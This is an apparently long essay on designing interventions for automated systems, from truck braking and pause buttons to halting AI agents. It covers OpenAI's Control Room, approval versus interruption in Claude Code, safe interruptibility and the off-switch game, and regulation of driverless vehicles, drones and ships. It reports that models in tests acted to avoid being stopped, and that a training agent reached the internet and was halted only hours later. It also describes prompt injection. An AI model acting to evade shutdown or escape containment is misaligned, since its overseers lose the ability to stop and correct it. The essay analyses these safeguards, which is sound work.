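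The need to switch it off may also be rarer than Herrmann's example suggests. In test drives by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, a modern system gave no false warnings on the motorway outside roadworks. The institute concluded that drivers should be able to switch the system off only where it is likely to misread objects beside the road, and suggested using a speed limit to identify such places. (A car that cuts in too closely is a real hazard, though, so braking for it might be unwelcome without counting as false.)

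Drivers can also override a system by accident. When DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, tested trucks from three manufacturers, moderate braking by the driver switched off one truck's emergency system. A driver who brakes too gently almost certainly wants more help from the truck. The UN regulation sensibly requires an override to involve an action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency.

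### Reluctance to use a costly stop

Herrmann also argues that people avoid the emergency stop because it may cause an expensive interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they let the process run or find an unofficial workaround. A cheap, temporary intervention would give them an option between stopping the process and letting it run. This is plausible, but Herrmann offers no measurements of how often people avoid pressing the button.

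The nearest evidence comes from people who stop their own work. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of observation at a water company, including shifts with six repair crews. Crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to a better-equipped crew. Those who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs. Nobody made them justify stopping, and they did not think of it as a safety decision.

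The same crews were less willing to stop when stopping would cause problems. Once they had dug a hole, they disliked leaving before the job was done, because they had to either fill it in for the next crew to dig out again or leave it open as a danger to the public. They also carried on with urgent jobs when no replacement crew was free. Havinga and colleagues saw a crew stop because of a safety checklist requirement only once, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, likewise found that stopping depends on circumstances as well as on the worker's willingness.

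The studies support Herrmann's main point that people stop more readily when stopping causes little disruption and someone can easily continue the work, although handing over a repair job differs from pressing a machine's emergency stop.

A simple calculation shows how much the cost could matter. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected danger is real, *H* the harm it would do, and *C* the cost of stopping. If the stop always works, it is worth using when

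*pH* > *C*.

Suppose a driverless truck seems to be heading for a parked loader, and a collision would cause $100,000 of damage. An emergency stop costs $2,000 in lost production, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is above 2%. A pause costs $20 but prevents the collision only nine times in ten, because it relies on the truck's own software. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above about 0.02%, so the operator can pause the truck on a much weaker suspicion.

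The emergency stop becomes the better choice when its extra reliability is worth the extra $1,980:

0.1 × *p* × $100,000 > $1,980,

which means when *p* is above about 20%. If someone is sitting in the loader, the harm is far greater. Valued at $10 million, it brings that threshold down to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a pause is useful for doubtful cases with limited damage, and that the emergency stop should remain the normal response when a person is in danger. Cheap pauses can also add up, since a hundred needless ones cost as much as one emergency stop.

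### Learning from repeated interventions

A temporary intervention leaves the system's settings as they were, so the same problem can recur. Herrmann proposes recording interventions and looking for patterns. He compares this to an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to a single cup. If almost everybody turns the knob, someone should change the standard amount.

The same applies to the truck brake. If drivers suspend it at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer could use location data to suppress it there automatically, with a clear warning in the cab. Herrmann wants people to make the final decision about such changes, advised by those who intervene most often. He also wants users to note why they intervened, because the fault could lie in the sensors, in how the software interprets their data or in the decision it makes.

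The reasons for overrides matter because a frequent override doesn't prove that the system is wrong. In the German survey, 53% of drivers found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, and people may switch off a correct warning because it annoys them. Suppose drivers suspend the automatic brake 200 times at one entrance. In 198 cases the gap opens up, and in the other two the driver has to brake hard. A manufacturer that counted only the overrides could not tell these cases apart. If it suppressed the automatic brake at that entrance, it would spare drivers 198 nuisances but remove the protection in the two cases that needed it.

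Since the system stays active during an intervention, it can record what it would have done and what then happened. In another of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator thinks a pump alarm is too sensitive. Before changing anything permanently, she can use old records to check whether a higher threshold would have missed alarms that proved correct.

Detailed records of interventions can conflict with privacy. *DroidRetriever* (2025) describes software that looks up information by operating the apps on a person's phone. The user can take over at any time and then tap "Return to Auto". The software logs that an intervention took place but not what the user did, which might include typing a password. Such a log can show where people often step in, but somebody has to ask them how they solved the problem.

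### When resuming is dangerous

Automatic resumption works well for the truck brake because it restores a protection while the driver remains in control. In the parking example, it restarts the car's movement. If the pause lasts 30 seconds and one of the children stops to tie a shoe, the car sets off towards the child.

A pause in dangerous movement should therefore not end just because time has run out. The driver could end the pause, or the car could wait until its sensors show that the way is clear, though this second method fails if the driver paused the car because it had missed the children. The two operators in Western Australia had a narrow escape for a similar reason. They were about to board their halted trucks, but the condition that held the trucks had ended and nobody had checked who was standing there.

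Restoring a protection can also be harmful if it no longer works properly. If an accident knocks a sensor out of position, a truck might brake for things that are not in its way. UNECE therefore lets manufacturers offer a special procedure that keeps automatic braking off for more than 15 minutes. The truck must have been standing still for at least two minutes, and the driver must complete a more complicated sequence, such as three separate actions. If equipment such as a snowplough blocks the sensors, a workshop, but not the driver, can disable the system for even longer. Requiring more effort to remove a protection for longer is a good principle for other machines too.

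People also need to know when the automation has taken over again. Schmidt and Herrmann ask what it should mean when someone in a self-driving car presses the accelerator and then lets go. The person may want to slow down or to have the car set its own speed again. If the car misinterprets the action, the person may expect the car to control the speed while the car leaves it to the person. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) proposes physical controls that move by themselves to match the state of the system. A light switch would flip when the automation turned the light off, and a person could still flip it back. A truck's brake switch could return to "on" in the same way, so the driver could feel its position without looking for a warning light.

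The automation must also check what changed while it was not in control. After a user taps "Return to Auto", *DroidRetriever* examines the current screen and reassesses how far the task has progressed. A driverless truck that resumed its old plan without this check might drive to a loading point that the operator had just closed.

Temporary intervention cannot replace an emergency stop that latches, and Herrmann does not propose that it should. He presents it as a third option between shutting a system down and letting it run. Unlike a latching stop, it may leave the system able to end an intervention that is becoming dangerous, if the designer allows this. Returning to automatic operation could save a driver who takes the wheel and then falls asleep. But if a person stopped the machine because its sensors were wrong, faulty readings from those same sensors could cause it to override the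 stop.

A mechanic under a warehouse cart needs it to stay still until the repair is finished, whatever its software calculates. Someone who sees a cart about to crush a colleague has no time to choose among six kinds of intervention. The pause and the emergency stop should therefore be separate controls that nobody could confuse, and pressing the emergency stop during a pause should cancel any automatic restart. Herrmann wants everyone affected by an intervention, not only the person who started it, to be able to tell when it begins and ends. On a paused cart, that could mean a light and a sign that it may move again, so the mechanic knows to press the emergency stop before crawling underneath.

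## Stopping AI agents

One button can make a warehouse cart safe because all its dangerous parts are in one place, but the parts of an AI agent run on several computers, many of which belong to other organisations. A language model selects each step, and a program carries it out using accounts and tools such as an email address, a payment card and a web browser. Stopping the model halfway through a task does not recall emails the agent has already sent or cancel orders it has scheduled.

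An operator can stop an agent in several ways, which have different effects:

- *Ending the model's output* keeps the agent from choosing any more steps. Steps already under way continue.
- *Revoking credentials*, meaning the passwords, keys and card numbers that the agent uses, makes other computers refuse its requests. This works even if a forgotten copy of the agent is still running somewhere.
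- *Cancelling queued jobs* removes steps that the agent has set up for later and that no longer need the model.
- *Undoing half-finished transactions* deals with what the agent has already done. Some actions have no real undo, so the operator has to offset them, for example by returning goods for a refund.

### Stopping a purchase

Suppose a school tells an agent to buy 30 chairs from the cheapest suppliers, and the agent reads the number as 300. The office manager notices and presses stop. By then the agent has started four things:

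| Action | State when the manager presses stop | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Order from supplier A | Paid and confirmed | Cancel it before the lorry leaves, or arrange a return |
| Order from supplier B | Bank is holding the money, but no confirmation has arrived | Ask whether the supplier has the order, then cancel it |
| Order from supplier C | Waiting for a discount that starts at midnight | Delete the scheduled job |
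| Email asking the caretaker to throw out the old chairs | Sent | Telephone him |

Stopping the model's output changes nothing already in this table, but it keeps the list from getting longer, so the manager should do it first. She should then delete the midnight order and block new payments on the agent's card. After that she can revoke the agent's logins and cancel the other orders, but she needs her own logins to the suppliers' websites. If the agent's were the only ones, revoking them would lock her out too.

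The system is in a safe state when the agent can't start anything new, no unwanted order is still being processed in someone else's system, and nobody is acting on an instruction the school has withdrawn. Like a stopped truck, the agent should stay stopped until a person releases it. The manager also needs a list of anything she could not undo.

Restarting the agent is also risky, because Supplier B may have accepted the order even though its confirmation never arrived. If the agent resumes and finds no confirmation, it may order again. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each order a unique number before sending it, so that the supplier's computer can detect and ignore a repeat.

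An immediate stop can also leave things worse than a slightly later one. If the agent is changing the school's internet provider and has cancelled the old contract but not yet signed the new one, halting it there could cut the school off. Letting the agent finish that transaction and accept no others would be better. But like a machine's controlled braking, this relies on the part that may be at fault, so the manager needs both kinds of stop.

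Designers can make every kind of stop easier by limiting what an agent can do before anyone reacts. Suppose a fault makes the agent repeat a $500 order every five seconds. A $5,000 limit on its card stops the spending after ten orders, in less than a minute, even if nobody is watching. Alternatively, the system could hold each order in an outbox for ten minutes before sending it to the supplier, so that a manager who notices the fault in that time can cancel the orders at no cost. This delay would be a nuisance for urgent purchases such as concert tickets, but it is acceptable for routine ones such as chairs.

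### OpenAI's halt system

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models in its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". It covers OpenAI's model training and testing jobs, including those in which models work as agents.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

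1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in a job. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends the job's identity number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers that run the model check whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, they refuse the request.

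The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers keep a temporary copy of recent permissions instead of rechecking them every time. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

Like a good stop on a machine, this design is separate from the task software and stops the work if the control system fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the stop works whether or not a researcher has built one into the program for a particular job. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse every request from the jobs it covers until it is working again, just as a truck stops when its heartbeat signal disappears.

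The drawback is that a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once. That is acceptable for research, where a halted job mostly wastes time and money. If a similar system controlled the school's agent, a fault could leave orders half-finished, and the clean-up would have to work without the model.

An agent that takes one action every five seconds, such as sending a message or submitting a form, can take seven actions in 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. At the same rate, that many agents would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds.

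| Time before output stops | Actions by one agent | Actions by 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 7 | 70,000 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 7.2 million |
| 2.5 hours | 1,800 | 18 million |

The number of actions an agent takes matters much less than what those actions can affect. Most steps in a mathematical proof harm nobody, but an agent that takes only seven actions can do serious harm if one of them deletes the only copy of a database.

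The longer times are realistic because the 35 seconds start only after a person or program has decided to stop the job. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert after the monitoring system detected worrying activity. If the alert was one of the most serious, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The two steps could take an hour, about a hundred times as long as the halt itself.

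On 20 September, an agent in training reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and stopping it took longer still. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Most of the delay therefore came after an employee had acknowledged the alert. Control Room can shorten that delay only once somebody has decided to use it.

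OpenAI has since automated more of the decision. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, sets out different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. In research, 日本時事新聞 reports, the company monitors all output from its most advanced models, and if a model reaches the internet, the system stops the job and calls the security staff. This saves human attention, but in August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

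A central halt also reaches only the computers that its owner controls. Stan reports that experts have doubts about off switches for large models, which run in data centres around the world designed to keep running when one part fails. A company may not control all of these centres. If the school runs its agent on a downloaded model, no developer can refuse the agent's requests, but the bank can still block the card.

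### Approving actions or interrupting them

The school could instead have made the agent ask before every action. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the questions by confining the agent to a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, but then had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They could also switch off all the questions, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

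In August 2026 Anthropic made a third option, "auto mode", the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, sorting commands into safe and dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence that people are careless than a high approval rate, because most requests are probably harmless. According to the developers' blog Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier caught 937, or 89%. People's rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

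Anthropic benefits when its agents run longer without interruption, so it has an interest in this result, but the difference is large enough that some bias in the choice of commands would be unlikely to reverse it. The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it misses 11% of cases. He worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. The school's agent might find such instructions on a supplier's web page, and the resulting purchases could look ordinary to a tired office manager.

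Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, a far higher rate than for its individual actions. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve individual actions with little attention. Some of the difference may arise because plans contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Still, it suggests that people think more carefully about a few large questions than about many small ones. The school's agent could ask the manager once, before it pays, whether to buy 300 chairs for $15,000, instead of asking before it opens each web page.

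Other users let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, gives figures from a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026:

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking each time | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

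Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance but step in more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says that they step in when something seems unusual. This shift from being in the loop to being on the loop is sensible if they monitor what the agent is doing.

Whether users are watching depends on how long the agent works. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch a screen that long in case something goes wrong. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how well interruption works, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Planting harmless errors in long tasks would measure this, much as staged hazards would for people supervising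 autonomous cars.

Requiring the user's approval before an agent acts suits the few actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Interruption comes after the agent has begun, so it suits work that the user can reverse, such as editing a document with a saved earlier version.

### Learning from interruptions

In tests, some models have acted to avoid being stopped, which is one reason to put the stop mechanism outside the agent. Theorists have studied how to build a system that has no incentive to avoid being stopped. Much of their work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn the most.

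Being stopped can distort what an AI agent learns. For example, a delivery robot might have two routes. The long one earns 8 points. The short one crosses a yard and earns 10 points, or nothing if the robot turns back. While builders are working in the yard, an operator sends the robot back half the time. The short route then earns an average of 5 points, so the robot may learn to take the long one and keep taking it after the builders have left.

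Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, puts their aim as designing agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the formal definition. An interruption scheme has three parts:

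- *I*, which is 1 while someone is pressing the button and 0 otherwise;
- *θ*, a number between 0 and 1 that can change over time;
- an interruption policy, such as "go back", which replaces the agent's own.

At each moment, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability *I* × *θ* and otherwise follows its own. The agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns, in the long run, the policy that would be best without interruptions.

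The learning method Q-learning meets this condition, but another, Sarsa, does not. Sarsa values entering the yard by what the robot actually does next. The robot drives on half the time and goes back the other half, so the value is 5 and the robot comes to prefer the long route. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the yard, even when the robot doesn't take it. That action is worth 10, so the robot still prefers the short route and goes back whenever the operator tells it to.

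Q-learning still has to choose to drive on often enough to learn that doing so is worth 10, so *θ* starts below 1 and rises towards it. Riedl and Harrison note that the method prevents the agent from learning the unwanted lesson only if one of its parameters changes slowly enough. While *θ* is 0.9, the agent ignores one stop command in ten, which would be unacceptable in a yard full of builders. Engineers would have to do that part of the training in a simulator or add a separate emergency stop that always works.

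*AI Safety Gridworlds* also lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without changes. Developers commonly train language models with these methods, so it matters how they score a run that a monitor has halted. If they give it a low score, the model may learn to avoid whatever triggers the monitor, which is not always the same as behaving well. If they leave the run out of training, the model learns from neither the halt nor the mistake that caused it.

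Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the interruption from the learning program. When someone presses the button, the robot's control program switches to a virtual environment, where it keeps receiving sensor readings and rewards as if nothing had happened. Meanwhile, the real robot stands still or an operator steers it. Because the interruption doesn't reduce the program's reward, it gives the program no reason to learn to avoid the button. Switching off learning while the button is down would be simpler, but a run that ends early would still earn less reward. If the operator has moved the robot in the meantime, the program may also treat the move as a result of its last action.

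The proposal needs a virtual environment that is close enough to the real one, and a way to return the program to the real one afterwards. If the virtual robot has delivered its parcel while the real one is still in the yard, the program's records will not match the real world when it returns. A simulator can probably represent a yard well enough, but if an agent was stopped while shopping for the school, it would be much harder to simulate the suppliers, their prices and their replies to emails. Hiding the stop also prevents the program from learning that the operator had a good reason for it.

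### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is meant to benefit a human but does not know exactly what the human wants. If the human switches the robot off, that is evidence that its action would have been a mistake.

The robot is considering one action and has three choices. It can act without waiting, switch itself off, or propose the action and defer to the human, who either allows it or switches the robot off. Being off is worth 0. Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

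0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A perfect human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by deferring, entirely because the human prevents bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a human who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad.

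Real people make mistakes, and asking them takes time. Let *e* be the chance that the human makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad, and let *c* be the cost of asking. The human now allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* − *c* = 6 − 10*e* − *c*.

This is more than the 2 from acting only while 10*e* + *c* is below 4.

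| Human error rate | Cost of asking | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | Defer |
| 30% | 0.5 | 2.5 | Defer |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | Act |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | Act |

In the last row, the human's decision is no better than a coin toss. It therefore carries no information about whether the robot should be switched off, and the robot gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide.

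The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's skill. If the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, then by the same calculation deferring is better only when 10*e* + *c* is below 10(1 − *p*). When asking has no downside (*c* = 0), the robot should defer only if the human is wrong less often than it would be. For example, a robot that is 60% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 40% of the time, and a robot that is 99% sure only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

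That can be the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But the calculation uses the robot's own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. The school's agent misread 30 as 300 and may have been almost certain that its order was correct, in which case the calculation would have led it not to ask.

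Larger possible losses make deferring to a human more attractive. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that acting will gain 10, but sees a 1% chance that it will lose 500. The expected value of acting is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. If the human errs with probability *e* and asking reduces the value by *c*, the expected value of deferring is 9.9 − 14.9*e* − *c*. If *c* is zero, the robot does better by deferring even to a human who errs a third of the time.

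All of these results depend on the following assumptions:

- The robot's only aim is to benefit the human.
- Its probabilities are reasonable.
- The human has a better idea than the robot of whether the action is good.
- The human's choice is the robot's only new source of information.
- There is a single decision, with no later ones to consider.

The first is the most doubtful, because it assumes that designers have already solved much of the problem. A robot with the wrong aim would treat the human's choice as evidence about the wrong thing, or ignore it. The game shows how a well-meaning robot could have a reason to accept being switched off, but not how to build such a robot or check that a robot is well-meaning.

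Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only one decision and one source of information. If the robot can learn what the human wants in another way, it has less reason to wait for an answer. They also show that designers cannot just make the robot extremely uncertain, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Companies may therefore prefer to sell robots that are more confident about what people want.

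Later theorists also questioned the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the model in standard game theory, with chance first setting the value of the action and only the human seeing that value. It reaches a similar balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes that version as more rigorous but artificial, and instead models the human as sending the robot a message. It finds that the human has no incentive to lie, though a tired or confused person could still mislead the robot unintentionally.

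*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but Claude Code's users let most dangerous commands through and did worse as the requests piled up. If the human in the example behaves similarly, allowing every good action but catching only 17% of the bad ones, deferring is worth 2.68, compared with 2 for acting. If the human catches only 5%, deferring is worth 2.2. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.5, asking is worthwhile early in the session, at the 17% rate, but not after 50 requests, at the 5% rate.

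An agent that asks for approval on everything can tire the manager until she no longer reviews its requests carefully. The school would do better to set a fixed rule, such as requiring approval for any order above $1,000, and have the payment system enforce it. The manager would then not have to approve small orders, such as paper clips, but would still see the order for 300 chairs, no matter how sure the agent was.

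## What laws require operators to be able to do

A school can set its own limits on a purchasing agent, but governments set some of the limits on driverless cars, drones, ships and weapons, and they have chosen very different ones. The rules are easier to compare on five points: which intervention must be possible, who must be able to make it, how continuously that person must be available, what happens if the link fails, and who is liable.

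### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and approve manoeuvres for it. If a removal van blocks the lane, for example, the car proposes a way round and sends the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the car must check it and go to a minimal risk condition instead if it would endanger anyone.

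The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car. The car must signal when it needs a decision, early enough for the supervisor to make one. Someone must always be on call, though, because the supervisor must deactivate the car without delay when its systems show that this is necessary, and must contact the passengers once it has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

If the radio link breaks or an intruder gets into it, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition in the safest place it can find. As with any heartbeat signal, one fault can stop many machines. If the mobile network failed across a city, every driverless car there would be looking for somewhere to stop at the same time.

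The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault, and its insurance must also cover the supervisor. Supervisors are personally liable only for their own mistakes. This sensibly keeps them from becoming a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for sudden failures they could do little about.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A British manufacturer therefore can't get a car authorised as self-driving and then rely on somebody to watch it. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have met this definition, because its safety depended on the person in the driver's seat.

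The Act allows two arrangements. In the first, a *user-in-charge* sits in the car and may have to take over after a warning (a "transition demand"). The car must keep driving itself during the warning period and handle the situation safely if the person never responds. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but only until the warning period ends, so someone who sleeps through the warning may commit an offence.

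In the second arrangement, nobody in the car has to do anything, and a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act does not say whether the operator must be able to stop the car remotely, or what the car must do without a signal. It leaves such matters to regulations and the conditions of each authorisation. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. After a crash, the vehicle's insurer normally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

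### California

California's rules are much more specific about remote staff. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, explains that both remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police and firefighters. The company must train them and tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) who its assistants are.

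They also need a driving licence, but the DMV told the Assembly's committee that a foreign one is valid. Waymo can therefore keep using agents in the Philippines, despite the objections in Senator Markey's report. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of cars have no such limit, even though they tire in the same way.

Since July 2026, the rules have required staff on a company's emergency telephone line to answer within 30 seconds and to already know the vehicle's situation. The 30-second limit also applies to the voice link in the car. During the San Francisco power cut, before the limit took effect, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

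The thirty-second limit applies to answering emergency calls, such as one from a fire captain, but not to the cars' own requests for assistance. A company could put three people on the emergency line, answer every call promptly, and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for an agent.

Under the new rules, officials can also order cars out of an emergency zone without speaking to anyone, by sending the company an electronic map of the zone. Within two minutes of receiving the map, the company must direct its cars to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The deadline applies to the company's order, so a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to get out.

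Companies now have to report each "immobilization" too, including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The definition covers only a car that stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it away, either on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes until an agent's advice gets it moving again apparently doesn't count. The reports might therefore have included few of the 1,593 long stops in the power cut beyond the 63 or so cars that people had to fetch.

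If a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, the police can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, starting on 1 July 2026 according to Inside Global Tech. The notice carries no set penalty. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a result.

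### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) requires much less. A company that carries goods or passengers without a human driver needs the state's authorisation. Its vehicles must be able to obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The company must also give the state a plan that tells emergency services how to remove the vehicle from the road and how to reach a "fleet support specialist", who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating.

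The law doesn't require that specialist to be able to stop the vehicle, and it doesn't say how quickly the specialist must answer. It has no separate rule for a lost link. A company could comply even if its trucks handled everything themselves and its specialist could only talk to the police.

While the driving system is on, Texas law treats it as the vehicle's operator. Any traffic citation goes to the holder of the authorisation, or to the owner if no one holds an authorisation. This rule doesn't determine who compensates an injured cyclist, which the law leaves to compulsory insurance and the ordinary courts.

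The Texas DMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which contains the detailed rules and the department's replies to comments, records that Austin asked it to require a 24-hour emergency contact so that city staff could keep cars out of emergency areas. The department replied that this was outside its powers. Austin can't require one either, because state law bars cities from regulating driverless vehicles. The state began enforcing the rules in mid-2026, and the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a way for the public to report serious safety concerns.

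### Cars without a wheel or a brake pedal

State rules like these deal mainly with how companies run their cars. The federal government regulates how manufacturers build them, and it is letting some leave out the controls people have traditionally used to intervene. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA allowed Amazon-owned Zoox to charge for rides in cars that have no steering wheel. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years but still needs state and local approval. In June, NHTSA had also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, but it had not finalized that change when it approved Zoox's cars.

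Morrison, the agency's head, said it was "removing unnecessary barriers to innovation" and providing strong enforcement while it creates performance requirements. For passengers, he has a good case. Zoox's four seats face inwards, so a pedal would be in front of somebody who can't see the road ahead. Even a passenger facing forwards would be in a worse position than the supervising drivers in takeover experiments, most of whom knew they might have to act. It would also be dangerous if a child could press the pedal on a fast road.

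The case for no longer requiring a steering wheel and pedal is weaker for people outside the car. A police officer can climb into an ordinary Waymo car and, once the company has released it, drive it off a tram line. A car with no steering wheel has to wait for a tow truck or a remote agent, and in a power cut there may be too few of either. California requires companies to help emergency crews use a manual override, but only if the car has one. A regulator could stop requiring the wheel and pedal but still require that someone on the spot be able to move the car at walking pace, for example with a controller that plugs into the bodywork.

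### Drones and ships

Under the ordinary US rules for small drones, a remote pilot must keep the aircraft in sight and may fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Each drone therefore effectively needs one person's continuous attention, which makes routine deliveries uneconomic.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The aircraft would fly itself. A *flight coordinator* would oversee it and intervene when necessary with simple commands, without steering it by hand. The coordinator would not need a pilot's licence. If the link failed, the drone would have to follow a preplanned response, such as returning to base. Responsibility would move from an individual pilot to the company, which would appoint an operations supervisor for all its flights. One kind of permit for parcel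 delivery would cover up to 100 drones in operation.

This is close to the arrangement for driverless taxis, except that a taxi that loses its link can usually wait at the kerb, while a drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts. If bad weather closed the landing site for 40 drones at once, the coordinators would face the same queue as Waymo's agents and have to clear it before the batteries ran out.

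The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous cargo ships. Its 2025 timetable calls for a voluntary version in 2026 and a mandatory one by 2030, which would take effect in 2032. IMO's working groups agreed early on that every such ship, however autonomous, needs a human master. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary, and may take charge of several ships at once only under certain conditions.

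The drafts also require a *fallback state*, which the ship enters when it can no longer stay within the conditions it was designed for. As with cars, the right fallback depends on where the ship is. Holding position may suit a ship that loses its link in mid-ocean, where the master might have an hour to restore contact. In a harbour channel the master may have only a minute or two, so the ship needs either a crew that can drop an anchor or a system that can do it alone.

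Keeping the role of master gives the courts someone to hold responsible, and maritime law is already written on the assumption that a ship has one. But a master ashore does a different job under the same title. Unlike a captain on the bridge, who can feel the engine stop, a master overseeing six ships from shore depends on an alarm and may be blamed for a problem that set off no alarm.

### Weapons

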